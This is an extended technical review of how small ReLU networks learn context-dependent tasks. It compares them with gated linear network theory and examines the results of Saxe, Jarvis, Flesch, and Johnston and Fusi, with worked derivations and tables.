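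With large random initial weights, there is usually no race. In the routing task, Saxe and colleagues found that networks with large initial weights still fitted the training routes but kept separate, random representations for each input domain and failed on new routes. Their loss fell smoothly and exponentially instead of in steps. But the shape of the loss curve is not a reliable test of lazy learning. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large, low-rank weights, the loss dropped exponentially at first and then showed the plateaus typical of rich learning.

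The simple version of the theory treats the gates as constant. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports simulations where this holds and others where it fails. With high-dimensional inputs and a unit that starts on for every example, one training step left the unit on for the positive examples and off for the negative ones. With fewer dimensions, this separation disappeared. When several units had output weights of the same sign, a unit could also turn off for some examples later in training.

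### How a unit acquires its gate

The gated theory compares gates that someone has already chosen, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that their equations contain no mechanism for selecting them. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, propose one for two-layer networks with small initial weights. They divide the hidden units into dormant units, whose weights are still close to zero, and active units, which contribute to the output. Training then alternates between two steps:

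1. Each dormant unit changes direction to increase its utility, which is the average product of its output and the error left by the active units. The loss hardly changes.
2. The first dormant unit to grow large enough becomes active. All active units then adjust together to reduce the loss, which drops sharply and leaves a new error for the remaining dormant units.

The steps separate because a small unit turns much faster than it grows. A ReLU unit grows at a rate proportional to the size of its weights, but the rate at which it turns does not depend on their size. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that, in its setting, the weights stay small for a period that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. A unit's gate depends only on the direction of its incoming weights, so the gate can settle while the unit still has almost no effect on the output.

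This account gives the same speeds as the neural race when applied to the XOR task with a margin. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from their formulas. For any Δ between 0 and √2, the utility of a unit with a positive output weight peaks at the direction (0, 0, 1), where the unit is on for both positive inputs, and at the direction of each positive input. At each peak, the utility of a unit with total weight size 1 is s/2, and the weights grow at a rate proportional to s, where s is the singular value of the matching pathway. Which peak a unit reaches depends on its starting direction. A wide network will contain units near every peak, and those with the largest s become active first. Once they have fitted the data, no error remains to make the others grow.

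Kunin and colleagues prove that the two-step description becomes exact as the initial weights approach zero in diagonal linear networks, a much simpler model in which each hidden unit receives one input, but they leave the general case open. In ReLU networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, the description predicted the loss curve well when the hidden layer was narrow. In wider networks, many units became active in quick succession, the steps in the loss merged into a smooth curve, and the predictions became less accurate.

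### Why units form groups and why groups can split

Zhang and colleagues give a different argument for why many units can act as one pathway. They show that if all the weights of one ReLU unit are a positive multiple of another's, they remain so throughout training. The two units have the same gate and are together equivalent to a single unit, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

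The best solution of a narrow network usually becomes a saddle point of a wider one, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Training slows near the saddle, leaves it by effectively adding one or a few units, and approaches the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They prove that the saddles and the paths between them exist, but they analyze whether training follows those paths only for linear and quadratic units. For ReLU networks, they give simulated examples.

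In one such example, ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to distinguish two handwritten digits. The middle plateau was longer for 3 and 5, the harder pair, than for 0 and 1. In a linear network, the singular value s that governs this plateau is 1.38 for the harder pair and 3.90 for the easier pair, so the difference in timing fits the rule that learning time scales as 1/s.

In *Compressive Sensing* (2026), the units of a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights also grouped early, pointing in only three directions after 3,000 steps. Such groups may not last, as *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows for a pair of units that turn towards the same direction, grow together until they reach a saddle, and then separate. A gating pattern measured on the first plateau may therefore belong to a temporary stage in which units share a direction, in which case a gated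 network with constant gates would describe only part of the training.

### How much the starting weights matter

The most complete proof for ReLU networks covers orthogonal inputs. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the limit where the initial weights approach zero, the network jumps from saddle to saddle and gains one new active unit each time.

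With orthogonal inputs, a training example changes a unit's summed input only for that example, and only while the unit is on for it. If the unit is off for an input at the start, it therefore stays off for that input. The sign of the unit's output weight stays the same during training. If it is positive, the unit increases its response to inputs with positive targets and loses its response to those with negative targets. The candidate gate is the set of inputs for which the unit was on at the start and whose targets have the same sign as its output weight. The unit grows at a speed equal to the square root of the sum of squared targets over the inputs in this set that the network has not yet fitted, divided by the number of training inputs.

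Suppose three inputs have targets 3, 4 and 2, and two units have positive output weights. At the start, unit A is on for the first two inputs and unit B for the last two. A's speed is √(9 + 16)/3, or 1.67, and B's is √(16 + 4)/3, or 1.49. A becomes active first and fits its two inputs. Only the third input is left for B to fit, so its speed falls to 0.67. B ends up responding almost entirely to the third input because A was slightly faster.

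Town and colleagues tested the theory on a network with six hidden units and 64 orthogonal inputs. The loss dropped at the times they had calculated from the initial weights.

More evidence points to the initial weights. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports 60 training runs with 4, 16 or 64 hidden units. In every run, the units aligned before the network fitted its target. The initial weights predicted how the units would divide the solution, with a correlation of at least 0.948 (on a logarithmic scale) at each width.

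The item-and-context code does not meet the proof's condition that inputs be orthogonal. "Canary in A" overlaps with "salmon in A" through the context and with "canary in B" through the item. Training on one input also changes a unit's summed input for those that overlap with it, so a gate that starts off can turn on later. This gives the data more influence over the final gates and allows units with different starting patterns to converge. The proof therefore does not show that gates stay fixed for this code, which remains a hypothesis to check against trained networks.

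The theory for deeper ReLU networks is still at an early stage. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the escape from the first saddle and finds a bias towards low-rank weights. *Compressive Sensing* describes extending early alignment beyond two layers as a largely open problem.

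## What does a ReLU network learn with three or more contexts?

In the main experiment by Jarvis and colleagues, a ReLU network learned the properties of eight items in three contexts. It behaved like a gated linear network with one pathway that is active for every input and three pathways that are each active in two of the three contexts, so no pathway was specific to one context. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the network shares units across contexts because shared pathways learn faster. The evidence for sharing is fairly strong, but their proof of the speed advantage relies on a simulation for the decisive comparison.

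### The task and the training

The network receives the 24 inputs described earlier, one for each combination of item and context. Its outputs form four blocks of properties. The first block applies in every context and follows a hierarchy in which all items are alive, only animals can move and only birds have feathers. Each of the other three blocks applies in one context, and its targets are zero in the other two. These blocks group the items somewhat differently, so two items that are similar in one context may be less similar in another.

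The network had one hidden layer of 700 ReLU units and a linear output layer. Jarvis and colleagues trained it by gradient descent on the squared error for 8,000 steps, using all 24 inputs in each step and a learning rate of 0.001. The initial weights had a scale of 10⁻⁷, small enough to put the network in the rich regime. The training objective had no penalty on weights or activity, and no term that encouraged or discouraged context-specific units.

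*A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the network reached zero error. The loss fell in sudden drops, each smaller than the one before, as the network learned broad distinctions first and finer ones later. After 1,500 steps it still applied some properties too widely, for example treating all birds as able to fly.

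### Four pathways that match the network

The matching gated network has four pathways of 100 units each:

- The common pathway is on for all 24 inputs.
- Pathway AB is on in contexts A and B.
- Pathway AC is on in contexts A and C.
- Pathway BC is on in contexts B and C.

All four pathways connect to every output, including the blocks for contexts in which they are off. The common pathway learns the best linear fit to the whole dataset, and the other three learn what remains. Their gates stay constant throughout training.

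This gated network's loss curve closely follows the ReLU network's, and the outputs that Jarvis and colleagues sampled during training also match. They mapped each network's hidden layer by multidimensional scaling, which places the inputs on a plane so that the distances between them resemble the distances between their hidden activities. The maps match too, with the inputs forming three clusters, one per context, and the eight items arranged differently in each cluster.

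In the earlier version, the researchers also taught the ReLU network a new property for only the first item in each context. The network extended the property to other items in that context, more strongly to those that resembled the first item. The gated network generalised in the same way.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude from this match that the ReLU network contains no context-specific units. The hidden-layer maps alone could not support that conclusion, because they depend only on distances, and rotating the hidden activity changes which units are active without changing any distance. Two other findings are more direct evidence about the units: a gated network with single-context pathways did not reproduce the loss curve, and clustering the trained units' gates produced the same four patterns.

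Constant gates are an idealisation. *Models of representation learning dynamics* (Saxe, 2025) lists three conditions under which a gated network exactly reproduces a ReLU network: the gates match on every example, no unit changes its gate, and the initial weights already line up with the directions in the data. A ReLU network with random initial weights does not meet these conditions because its gates start out random. Saxe notes that small random weights often make the approximation good, "but not always". The close match in this experiment suggests that the gates settled while the weights were still too small to affect the output.

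### How shared pathways produce an answer for one context

Suppose the canary has one property in each context-specific block: it is yellow (block A), lives in trees (block B) and sings (block C). Only the property that belongs to the current context should be active.

The common pathway is linear and always on, so it cannot select a property by context. Since each of the three properties is due in one context out of three, its best fit for the item's contribution is 1/3 everywhere. The other pathways must supply the remainder:

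| Context | Remainder for "yellow" | Remainder for "lives in trees" | Remainder for "sings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| C | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Each column adds up to zero because the common pathway has already learned the average over contexts. The contributions of AB and AC must add up to the first row, those of AB and BC to the second, and those of AC and BC to the third. Adding the three rows gives zero and counts every pathway twice, so the three pathways' contributions also add up to zero. BC must therefore contribute the negative of the first row, which is −2/3 for "yellow" and 1/3 for each of the other properties. In general, a pathway contributes −2/3 to the block for the context in which it is off and 1/3 to the other two.

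In context A, the contributions are:

| Pathway | "Yellow" | "Lives in trees" | "Sings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| AB | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| AC | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| BC | off | off | off |
| **Total** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

The pathways cancel one another's errors. AB raises the output for "lives in trees" in context A, where it should be zero, and AC offsets the increase. Without BC, the network would still give the correct outputs in context A, but in context B its three outputs would be 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 instead of 0, 1 and 0.

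The value of 1/3 applies only to the part of a property that varies between items. The common pathway also receives the context cue, so it can learn how frequent a property is in each context. If only the canary is yellow, the average target for "yellow" in context A is 1/8. The common pathway's output for the canary is then 0.42 in A and 0.29 in B and C, and its output for each other item is 0.08 in A and −0.04 in B and C. The other pathways' contributions are the fractions in the tables multiplied by 7/8 for the canary, which is how far its target exceeds the average, and by −1/8 for each other item.

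The opening example used ½ AB + ½ AC − ½ BC to produce "yellow" only in context A, without a common pathway. That solution is equivalent to the present one because exactly two of the three shared pathways are on for any item and context, so half the sum of AB, AC and BC can replace the common pathway. The task therefore does not require a common pathway, which appears because it learns first.

Jarvis and colleagues use gated pathways. The common pathway receives both the item and the context cue, and the others receive only the item. A ReLU unit needs the cue to set its gate, so other units have to cancel the cue's effect on its activity, as units P and Q did in the earlier example.

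### Context-specific units could compute the same answers

Nothing about the final outputs requires units to be on in two contexts. A pathway that is on only in context A could supply the first row of remainders directly:

| Pathway in context A | "Yellow" | "Lives in trees" | "Sings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A only | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0** | **0** |

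Two more pathways complete the solution, one active only in context B and the other only in context C. A network could also do without the common pathway and have each context's pathway learn all the properties that apply in that context. It would then learn the context-independent properties three times.

ReLU units can implement all of these gates, so training determines which ones the network uses. Any claim that the network tends to develop shared units must be about how quickly it learns them compared with the alternatives.

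### Does the proof show that sharing is fastest?

According to Proposition 4.2, exactly one set of gates reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units, and this set also learns fastest. In their proof, Jarvis and colleagues eliminate the alternatives in stages.

The analysis begins with pathways that receive only some of the inputs or connect to only some of the outputs. Removing an input or output deletes a column or row from the matrix of input-output correlations. By a version of the Cauchy interlacing theorem, this cannot increase any of the singular values, which set the speed of learning. A pathway connected to all inputs and outputs therefore learns at least as fast as one connected to only some of them, but the theorem does not guarantee that it learns strictly faster.

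At the start of training, all inputs and targets are zero or positive, so including another input can only add to the correlations. The common pathway, which is on for every input, therefore has a larger top singular value than any other pathway and learns fastest at first.

Once the common pathway has finished learning, however, some of the remaining targets are negative, so adding another context can cancel correlations as well as strengthen them. For the canary, the pathway that is on only in context A receives the targets 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The pathway that is on in contexts B and C receives the targets for both, which add up to −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, the same values with opposite signs.

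The same holds for every item, because each item's remainders add up to zero over the contexts. The context cue makes no difference either, because within a context the remainders add up to zero over the items. The correlation matrix of a pathway that is off only in A is therefore the negative of the matrix of a pathway that is on only in A. Changing the sign of a matrix does not change its singular values, so the two pathways learn at the same speed at this stage.

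Jarvis and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their definitions and also applies when the three blocks have different structures. The interlacing theorem therefore cannot determine whether pathways are shared or context-specific, because it compares a matrix with a smaller matrix inside it, and these two matrices have the same size and the same singular values.

The proof relies on simulation for this last comparison. Jarvis and colleagues trained one gated network with the common pathway and three single-context pathways, and another with the common pathway and three two-context pathways. The second learned faster and matched the ReLU network. They also trained a network with the common pathway and all six of the other pathways, and the single-context pathways remained inactive.

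These simulations are evidence that sharing wins for the dataset and initial weights tested, but they do not prove that it wins in general. The argument that only these alternatives remain also depends on Lemma 4.1, which excludes some gates that a ReLU unit can produce.

### Four and five contexts

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the experiment with three, four and five contexts, using the same hierarchy in every block of properties. With C contexts, the corresponding gated network again had a common pathway, plus C pathways that were each on in all but one context. With four contexts, for example, it had five pathways, four of which were each on in three contexts. The loss curves of the ReLU and gated networks again matched closely.

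The arithmetic extends to any number of contexts, C. The common pathway contributes 1/C to each context-specific property. A pathway that is off in one context contributes −(C − 1)/C to the properties specific to that context and 1/C to those specific to the other contexts. With five contexts, the property that should be active receives 1/5 from the common pathway and 1/5 from each of the four other pathways that are on, for a total of 1. A property that belongs to another context receives 1/5 from the common pathway, 1/5 from each of three others and −4/5 from the last, for a total of 0.

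The symmetry also yields an exact formula for learning. Take one distinction between items, such as animals against plants. Let B be the strength with which a pathway has learned it, S its singular value in the remaining targets, and D the variance of the input along it while the pathway is on. Three facts are enough:

1. Any two of these pathways are on together in C − 2 of the C − 1 contexts in which each is on, so their shared input variance is D(C − 2)/(C − 1).
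2. By symmetry, all C pathways have the same strength B at any time.
3. Their output directions add up to zero, so the other C − 1 pathways together push the output in the direction opposite to the first, with strength B.

The pathway's own contribution reduces the error by BD, and the others increase it again by BD(C − 2)/(C − 1). The net reduction is BD/(C − 1), which gives

τ dB/dt = 2B × [S − BD/(C − 1)]

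Starting from B₀, the strength is

B(t) = K / [1 + (K/B₀ − 1) × exp(−2St/τ)], with K = (C − 1)S/D

For C = 3, the final strength K is twice what a pathway with the same S and D would reach alone, because each pathway has to make up for what the others cancel.

Jarvis and colleagues give the correct differential equation, but their solutions omit the minus sign in the exponent and the factor C − 1 inside the bracket. As printed, the formula would start at C − 1 times the initial strength and fall to zero. They also give the overlap between two pathways' output directions as −1/6 for four contexts and −1/12 for five, but the correct values are −1/3 and −1/4. Their predicted curves match the simulations, so these errors are probably only in the text.

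The formula strengthens the earlier result about speed. A single-context pathway is on for each item once, while a pathway that is off in one context is on for it C − 1 times. The single-context pathway's input variance is therefore D/(C − 1). It never overlaps with the other single-context pathways, so nothing cancels its output. Its equation is

τ dB/dt = 2B × [S − B × D/(C − 1)]

Because this is the same equation, both types of pathway would learn at the same speed throughout if they started from equal strength after the common pathway had finished. The difference Jarvis and colleagues observed must therefore come from something this stage of the theory leaves out.

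### Where the speed advantage may come from

In the earlier version, Jarvis and colleagues attribute the advantage to sharing computational units. But a network with one hidden layer cannot gain speed from shared weights the way Saxe and colleagues' routing network did, because each of its weights belongs to a single pathway.

A more likely explanation is that the shared pathways grow faster at first. All the pathways start growing at the same time, before the common pathway has learned anything. At that stage, the error still contains the full targets, which are positive, so pathways that are on in more contexts grow faster. This explanation is an inference from the equations, and Jarvis and colleagues do not test it.

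When every block has the same hierarchy, the size of the head start is easy to estimate. Consider a pathway that is on in a of the C contexts. For a given distinction between items, its correlation with the context-independent block is proportional to a, because those properties are due every time. Its correlation with each of the a context-specific blocks is proportional to 1, because those properties are due once. The singular value is the length of this list of numbers:

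s before = √(a² + a)

After the common pathway has learned the distinction, its correlation with the context-independent block is zero. The correlation is 1 − a/C with each of the a blocks whose contexts turn the pathway on, and −a/C with each of the others. The length is now

s after = √(a(C − a)/C)

The second formula gives the same value for a = 1 and a = C − 1, as the sign argument requires.

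By the time the common pathway, with singular value s₁, has learned the distinction, the weights of a pathway with singular value s have grown from ε to about ε^(1 − s/s₁), by the same estimate as for competing modes in a linear network. With three contexts and ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.07 for a two-context pathway and 0.004 for a single-context pathway. Both then grow at the same rate, but the single-context pathway has much more growth left.

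The last column of the table shows the estimated time each type of pathway would then need to learn its part, relative to the pathways that are on in all contexts except one.

| Contexts | Pathway is on in | s before | s after | Relative time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.45 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.46 | 0.87 | 1 |
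| 5 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.45 | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.46 | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 1 |

(The values of s omit a factor that is the same for every pathway in a given dataset. The estimate assumes constant gates and very small initial weights. It also ignores the time a pathway needs to redirect its output weights from the full targets to the remaining ones.)

The cases with four and five contexts are the most informative. With four contexts, pathways that are on in two contexts have the largest singular value after the common pathway has finished, so the network should learn them if only this later stage mattered. Jarvis and colleagues instead found that the ReLU network behaved as if its pathways were on in three contexts, which the early growth would explain. However, the only gated network they list for this case has three-context pathways, so they may not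 have compared it directly with two-context pathways.

A head start would also explain why the single-context pathways stayed inactive when all six types trained together. They would still have been small by the time the two-context pathways had removed the error. In his lecture, Saxe says that larger initial weights are one factor that makes a pathway learn faster, and early growth has the same effect.

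This argument depends on a pathway being able to gain strength from several contexts before the common pathway has learned what they share. It does not need the context-independent properties. Without them, s before would be √a, and the pathways in the table would finish in the same order.

One could test the head-start explanation by training the common pathway to completion first, then adding the other pathways with equal, very small weights. If the head start is the cause, shared and single-context pathways should then learn equally fast in a three-context task. With four contexts and the same hierarchy in each block, pathways active in two contexts should learn faster than those active in three. If the more widely shared pathways still learned faster, the head start could not be the whole explanation.

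It is also unclear how far the "all contexts except one" pattern extends. As the number of contexts rises from three to five, the pathways are on in 67%, 75% and 80% of them, which Jarvis and colleagues describe as a growing bias towards reuse. With two contexts, the same rule would give pathways that are on in only one.

### A second hidden layer

Jarvis and colleagues found much the same arrangement when they added a second hidden layer to the three-context network. The first layer stayed on for every input, and the second contained a common pathway and pathways that were on in two of the three contexts.

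Saxe and colleagues' argument about shared weights applies to part of this network. The weights into the first hidden layer belong to all four pathways and receive updates through each of them. This may help explain why the first layer remains shared, though Jarvis and colleagues do not separate the effect of these shared updates from that of the correlations.

Training became slower and less regular with additional hidden layers. The common pathway lined up with the data after about 500 steps, but the context pathways appeared only after about 12,000, longer than the entire training of the one-hidden-layer network. In the slides for their conference talk, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) call the dynamics with additional layers "inconsistent". The drops in loss and the alignment of the weights happened at different times across the 100 runs of each network.

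The equations for deep linear networks suggest why timing varies more. Saxe shows that in a network with L weight matrices of equal strength, a weak mode of strength a grows at a rate proportional to a^(2 − 2/L). With one hidden layer (L = 2), the rate is proportional to a, so growth is exponential and starting eight times weaker adds a fixed delay. With two hidden layers (L = 3), the rate is proportional to a^(4/3). The waiting time is then proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the initial strength, so starting eight times weaker doubles it. Small differences between random initial weights can therefore cause large differences in timing.

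Because runs varied, Jarvis and colleagues compared the ReLU run closest to the average ReLU curve with the gated run closest to the average gated curve. The two curves agreed closely, with drops and plateaus at similar relative times, and the outputs sampled on the plateaus agreed exactly. The spread between runs was also similar for both kinds of network.

This is weaker evidence than the match for one hidden layer, because it shows only that two groups of runs typically behave similarly, not that a gated network reproduces one particular ReLU network throughout training. Jarvis and colleagues report that neither kind of network learned the optimal features in every run. Their uniqueness argument does not extend to this case, because it uses a limit on gates that they derived for one hidden layer.

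## When do units specialise in a single context?

In several experiments, ReLU networks trained on two contexts developed units that were active in one context and silent in the other. These findings are compatible with the shared pathways that Jarvis and colleagues found with three or more contexts, because when there are only two contexts, a unit that is active in all but one is active in only one. The number of units that specialised also depended on the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the form of the input and the number of tasks.

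### Small initial weights

For the blob task described earlier, Flesch and colleagues used a network with 27 inputs (25 for the image's pixels and two for the context cue), 100 hidden ReLU units and one output. The network had to predict a reward between −2 and 2, which depended on the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. They trained 30 networks at each of several initial weight scales, from 0.01 to 3, and mixed the two contexts at random.

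With the smallest initial weights, up to about 60% of the hidden units were context-specific. Most of these units had a positive weight from one context input and a negative weight from the other, and their image weights followed the position that mattered in their own context. With large initial weights, the units' responses varied more. However, a network that started with large weights also learned the structured solution if the training objective penalised large weights.

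About 35% of the active units were on in both contexts. These units started with strong positive weights from both context inputs, and Flesch and colleagues suggest that the initial signs of a unit's context weights determine its later role. If only these signs mattered, chance would give half of all units context weights of opposite sign, a quarter two positive weights and a quarter two negative weights. Units with two negative weights would stay off, so two-thirds of the active units would be specific to one context, close to the observed 65%. The split may therefore depend more on random initialisation than on a race between pathways.

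Flesch and colleagues also silenced each group of units in turn. Silencing the units that were on in both contexts did not reduce accuracy, but silencing the context-specific ones reduced it to about 70%. If the networks had used a common pathway plus corrections, the common pathway would have learned half the horizontal position plus half the vertical position, leaving half the horizontal position minus half the vertical one for the context-specific pathway in the first context. Silencing the common pathway would then have left the output with the right sign for only 19 of the 25 blob positions in each context, an accuracy of 76%. The context-specific units in these networks evidently produced the whole answer, which also fits the finding that they responded mainly to the relevant position.

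### Training order and the context cue

People and ordinary networks respond to training order in opposite ways. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which people learned two rules for judging trees. Those who practised one rule at a time (blocked training) did better in the final test than those who practised both in random order (interleaved training). The researchers then trained networks on the blob task in both orders.

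In an ordinary network with small initial weights, 20% of the hidden units became task-selective under interleaved training. None did under blocked training, and the network forgot the first task while learning the second. The 20% is not comparable with the earlier 60% because, to count as task-selective here, a unit also had to follow the relevant position and ignore the irrelevant one.

Blocked training produced no context-specific units because the context cue never changes within a block. The cue therefore acts like a constant bias, and the error does not push the weights from the two cues apart.

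Flesch, Nagy and colleagues made two changes to bring the network closer to the human learners. They made the cue "sluggish" by replacing it with a running average:

cue now = (1 − α) × current context + α × previous cue

If α is 0.9, the cue moves only a tenth of the way to its new value on the first trial after the context changes, and it takes 22 trials in the same context to cover 90% of the distance. The cue is therefore nearly always right in a long block, but in an interleaved sequence it mostly reflects earlier trials.

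The other change was a Hebbian step after each gradient step. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together. The version in this study, Oja's rule, changes a hidden unit's incoming weights w by

Δw = η × y × (x − w × y)

where x is the input, y the unit's summed input and η a learning rate. The rule finds the direction along which the inputs vary most. For two context cues, that direction runs from one context to the other, so the unit acquires a positive weight from one cue and a negative weight from the other even if no error calls for it. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* argues that everyday surroundings could drive this kind of learning, because different tasks tend to occur in different places.

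With a very sluggish cue, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues found that 41.3% of the hidden units were task-selective after blocked training, while 99.4% were task-agnostic after interleaved training. The ordinary network showed the reverse pattern, so neither training order favours specialised units by itself. Specialisation depends on whether training can link a reliable cue to the units' gates. The blocked result presumably depends on the Hebbian step, since blocked training without it produced no task-selective units. That step required a careful balance between the two learning rates, and the network forgot more of the first task when the blocks were longer.

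The 99.4% figure describes a different kind of sharing from the one Jarvis and colleagues found, in which units AB, AC and BC jointly produce the right answer in every context. The task-agnostic units in the sluggish network applied one compromise rule to both contexts. This rule worked for images that required the same response in both, but often failed for the rest. The units were active in both contexts because the network had not learned to separate the two contexts.

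### How Johnston and Fusi vary the input

Johnston and Fusi made the form of the input their main variable, whereas Flesch and colleagues kept it fixed. They describe each stimulus by binary features. In most of their simulations, three features matter for the answers and four are irrelevant. Two further variables, exactly one of which is on, indicate the context. Seven features and two contexts give 256 different inputs.

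The network receives each input as a list of 600 numbers, built from two parts. In the *disentangled* part, every variable has its own direction, so inputs with many features in common are similar. In the *unstructured* part, each of the 256 combinations has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. A large red fruit in one context is then no more similar to the same fruit in the other context than to a small green one. The full input is a mixture:

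input = t × disentangled part + (1 − t) × unstructured part

At t = 1, the inputs vary along only eight directions, seven for the features and one for the context. At t = 0, they vary along as many directions as 256 inputs allow.

With disentangled inputs, a rule that changes with context usually requires gates, for the same reason that XOR does. But with unstructured inputs, a linear readout can already make any classification, so the hidden layer does not have to separate the contexts.

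A task in this study is one yes-or-no output. Each of the two contexts has its own independent random linear rule, which determines the correct answer from the three relevant features. The network has 200 hidden ReLU units and learns between one and 20 tasks at once. Johnston and Fusi imposed no wiring constraint to favour separate groups of units, and they list no activity penalty, although such a penalty can also encourage specialisation.

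### Two measures of modularity

Johnston and Fusi detect explicit modularity by averaging each unit's activity over 1,000 stimuli from each context. A unit counts as context-specific if its average is below 0.01 in every context but one. The *contextual fraction* is the number of such units divided by the total number of hidden units, including any that never respond.

Implicit modularity calls for a measure that does not depend on single units. Johnston and Fusi first split the stimuli by context and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the hidden activity varies in each half. They then calculate the overlap between the two sets of directions:

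overlap = Tr(U₁ᵀ U₂ U₂ᵀ U₁) / min(P₁, P₂)

The columns of U₁ and U₂ are the directions for the two halves, P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of directions in each, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they span perpendicular spaces.

A low overlap between contexts isn't enough to show modularity, because in an unstructured code any variable splits the activity into separate spaces. Johnston and Fusi therefore repeat the calculation for every other feature and define

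subspace specialisation = log(average overlap for features / overlap for contexts)

with negative values set to zero. Suppose the overlap is 0.2 for the contexts and averages 0.6 for the features. The specialisation is then log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. If both overlaps are 0.2, it is zero.

### Three regimes

The two measures divide the trained networks into three groups:

| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
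|---|---|---|
| Mostly disentangled (low-dimensional) | Explicit modularity | Explicit modularity |
| Mostly unstructured (high-dimensional) | No modularity | Implicit modularity |

With disentangled inputs, groups of context-specific units appeared even when the network learned a single task. As the unstructured part of the inputs grew, these units became rarer, and beyond a critical mixture they largely disappeared. Beyond that point, networks trained on only a few tasks had unstructured hidden layers, while networks trained on more tasks represented the contexts in separate subspaces without using separate units for each.

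The borders between the regimes depend on the cut-offs. Johnston and Fusi label a network explicitly modular if more than 5% of its units are context-specific. They label any other network implicitly modular if its subspace specialisation exceeds 0.05. Context-specific units can therefore be a minority in an explicitly modular network, and even the highest contextual fractions in their plots are below one half.

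### Why more tasks favour a split by context

Suppose the network must pick ripe fruit in context A and large fruit in context B. One solution uses separate units for A and B, which leaves a simple linear rule in each context. Another uses separate units for ripe and unripe fruit. Unripe fruit should then be picked only if it is large and the context is B, and ripe fruit should be picked unless it is small and the context is B. A linear readout can express both rules. This second solution is the item gating described earlier, except that a feature determines which units are active, rather than a single item.

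If the network must also learn a second task, to pick red fruit in context A and heavy fruit in context B, the split by ripeness does not help with that task. Even among ripe fruit, the correct answer still depends on colour in one context and weight in the other. A split by colour or by weight would solve the second task but not the first, so only the split by context works for both.

Johnston and Fusi calculate how fast the alternatives disappear. They assume that each rule depends on one of D relevant features, chosen at random. A split by a given feature still works after one new task if the task uses that feature in at least one context, or if it uses the same other feature in the same direction in both. The probability of this is

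p = 1 − ((D − 1)/D)² + (D − 1)/(2D²)

After T tasks, the expected number of features that could still replace the context is D × pᵀ:

| Relevant features | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The simulations were consistent with this argument. For disentangled inputs, subspace specialisation increased with the number of tasks, and did so sooner when there were more relevant features. The simulated rules could combine several features, so the result does not depend on the simplifying assumption.

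Counting the possible splits does not fully explain why units specialise in a single context. Context-specific units already appeared with one task, when two other splits were still available on average, so something else must have favoured the split by context. The count also shows only that gates should follow context. With three or more contexts, it does not determine whether a unit should be on in one context or several.

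High-dimensional inputs require a different explanation, because a linear readout can solve the tasks without any split. Johnston and Fusi propose that the hidden layer then inherits its structure from the required outputs. Under the same assumption about the rules, the effective dimensionality of the outputs for T tasks and C contexts is

T / (1 + (T − 1)/(C × D))

With two contexts and three relevant features, there are 4 output directions for ten tasks, and there can never be more than 6. The network must therefore map 256 separate input directions onto a few output directions, which differ between contexts. As this account predicts, implicit modularity appeared sooner when there were fewer relevant features, the opposite of the result for disentangled inputs.

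### Learning speed sets the transition

Johnston and Fusi attribute the decline in context-specific units to the network learning faster from the unstructured part of the input than from the disentangled part. At each mixture t, they trained one network on the disentangled part alone and another on the unstructured part alone, with each part at the strength it has in the mixture, and compared the two networks' average loss over training. In networks trained on the full input, the contextual fraction began to fall at about the mixture where the unstructured part became faster to learn from.

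With fewer irrelevant features, the unstructured part was easier to learn from, and the context-specific units began to disappear at a higher t.

This follows from the formula for a pathway's singular value s. With N equally likely, orthogonal inputs of length about 1, a pathway that is always on has s = 1/√N. Each extra binary feature doubles N, which divides s by √2. In the disentangled part, L variables share a total variance of 1, so each has size 1/√L. If one feature determines the answer in a context, a pathway that is on only in that context has s = 1/(2√L), which hardly changes when a feature is added.

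| Irrelevant features | L | N | s, disentangled | s, unstructured | Equal speed at t = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 7 | 64 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 9 | 256 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

These values are rough estimates from the formula, not results from Johnston and Fusi. The formula assumes plain gradient descent from very small weights, whereas Johnston and Fusi used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Even so, the order of the last column matches their finding.

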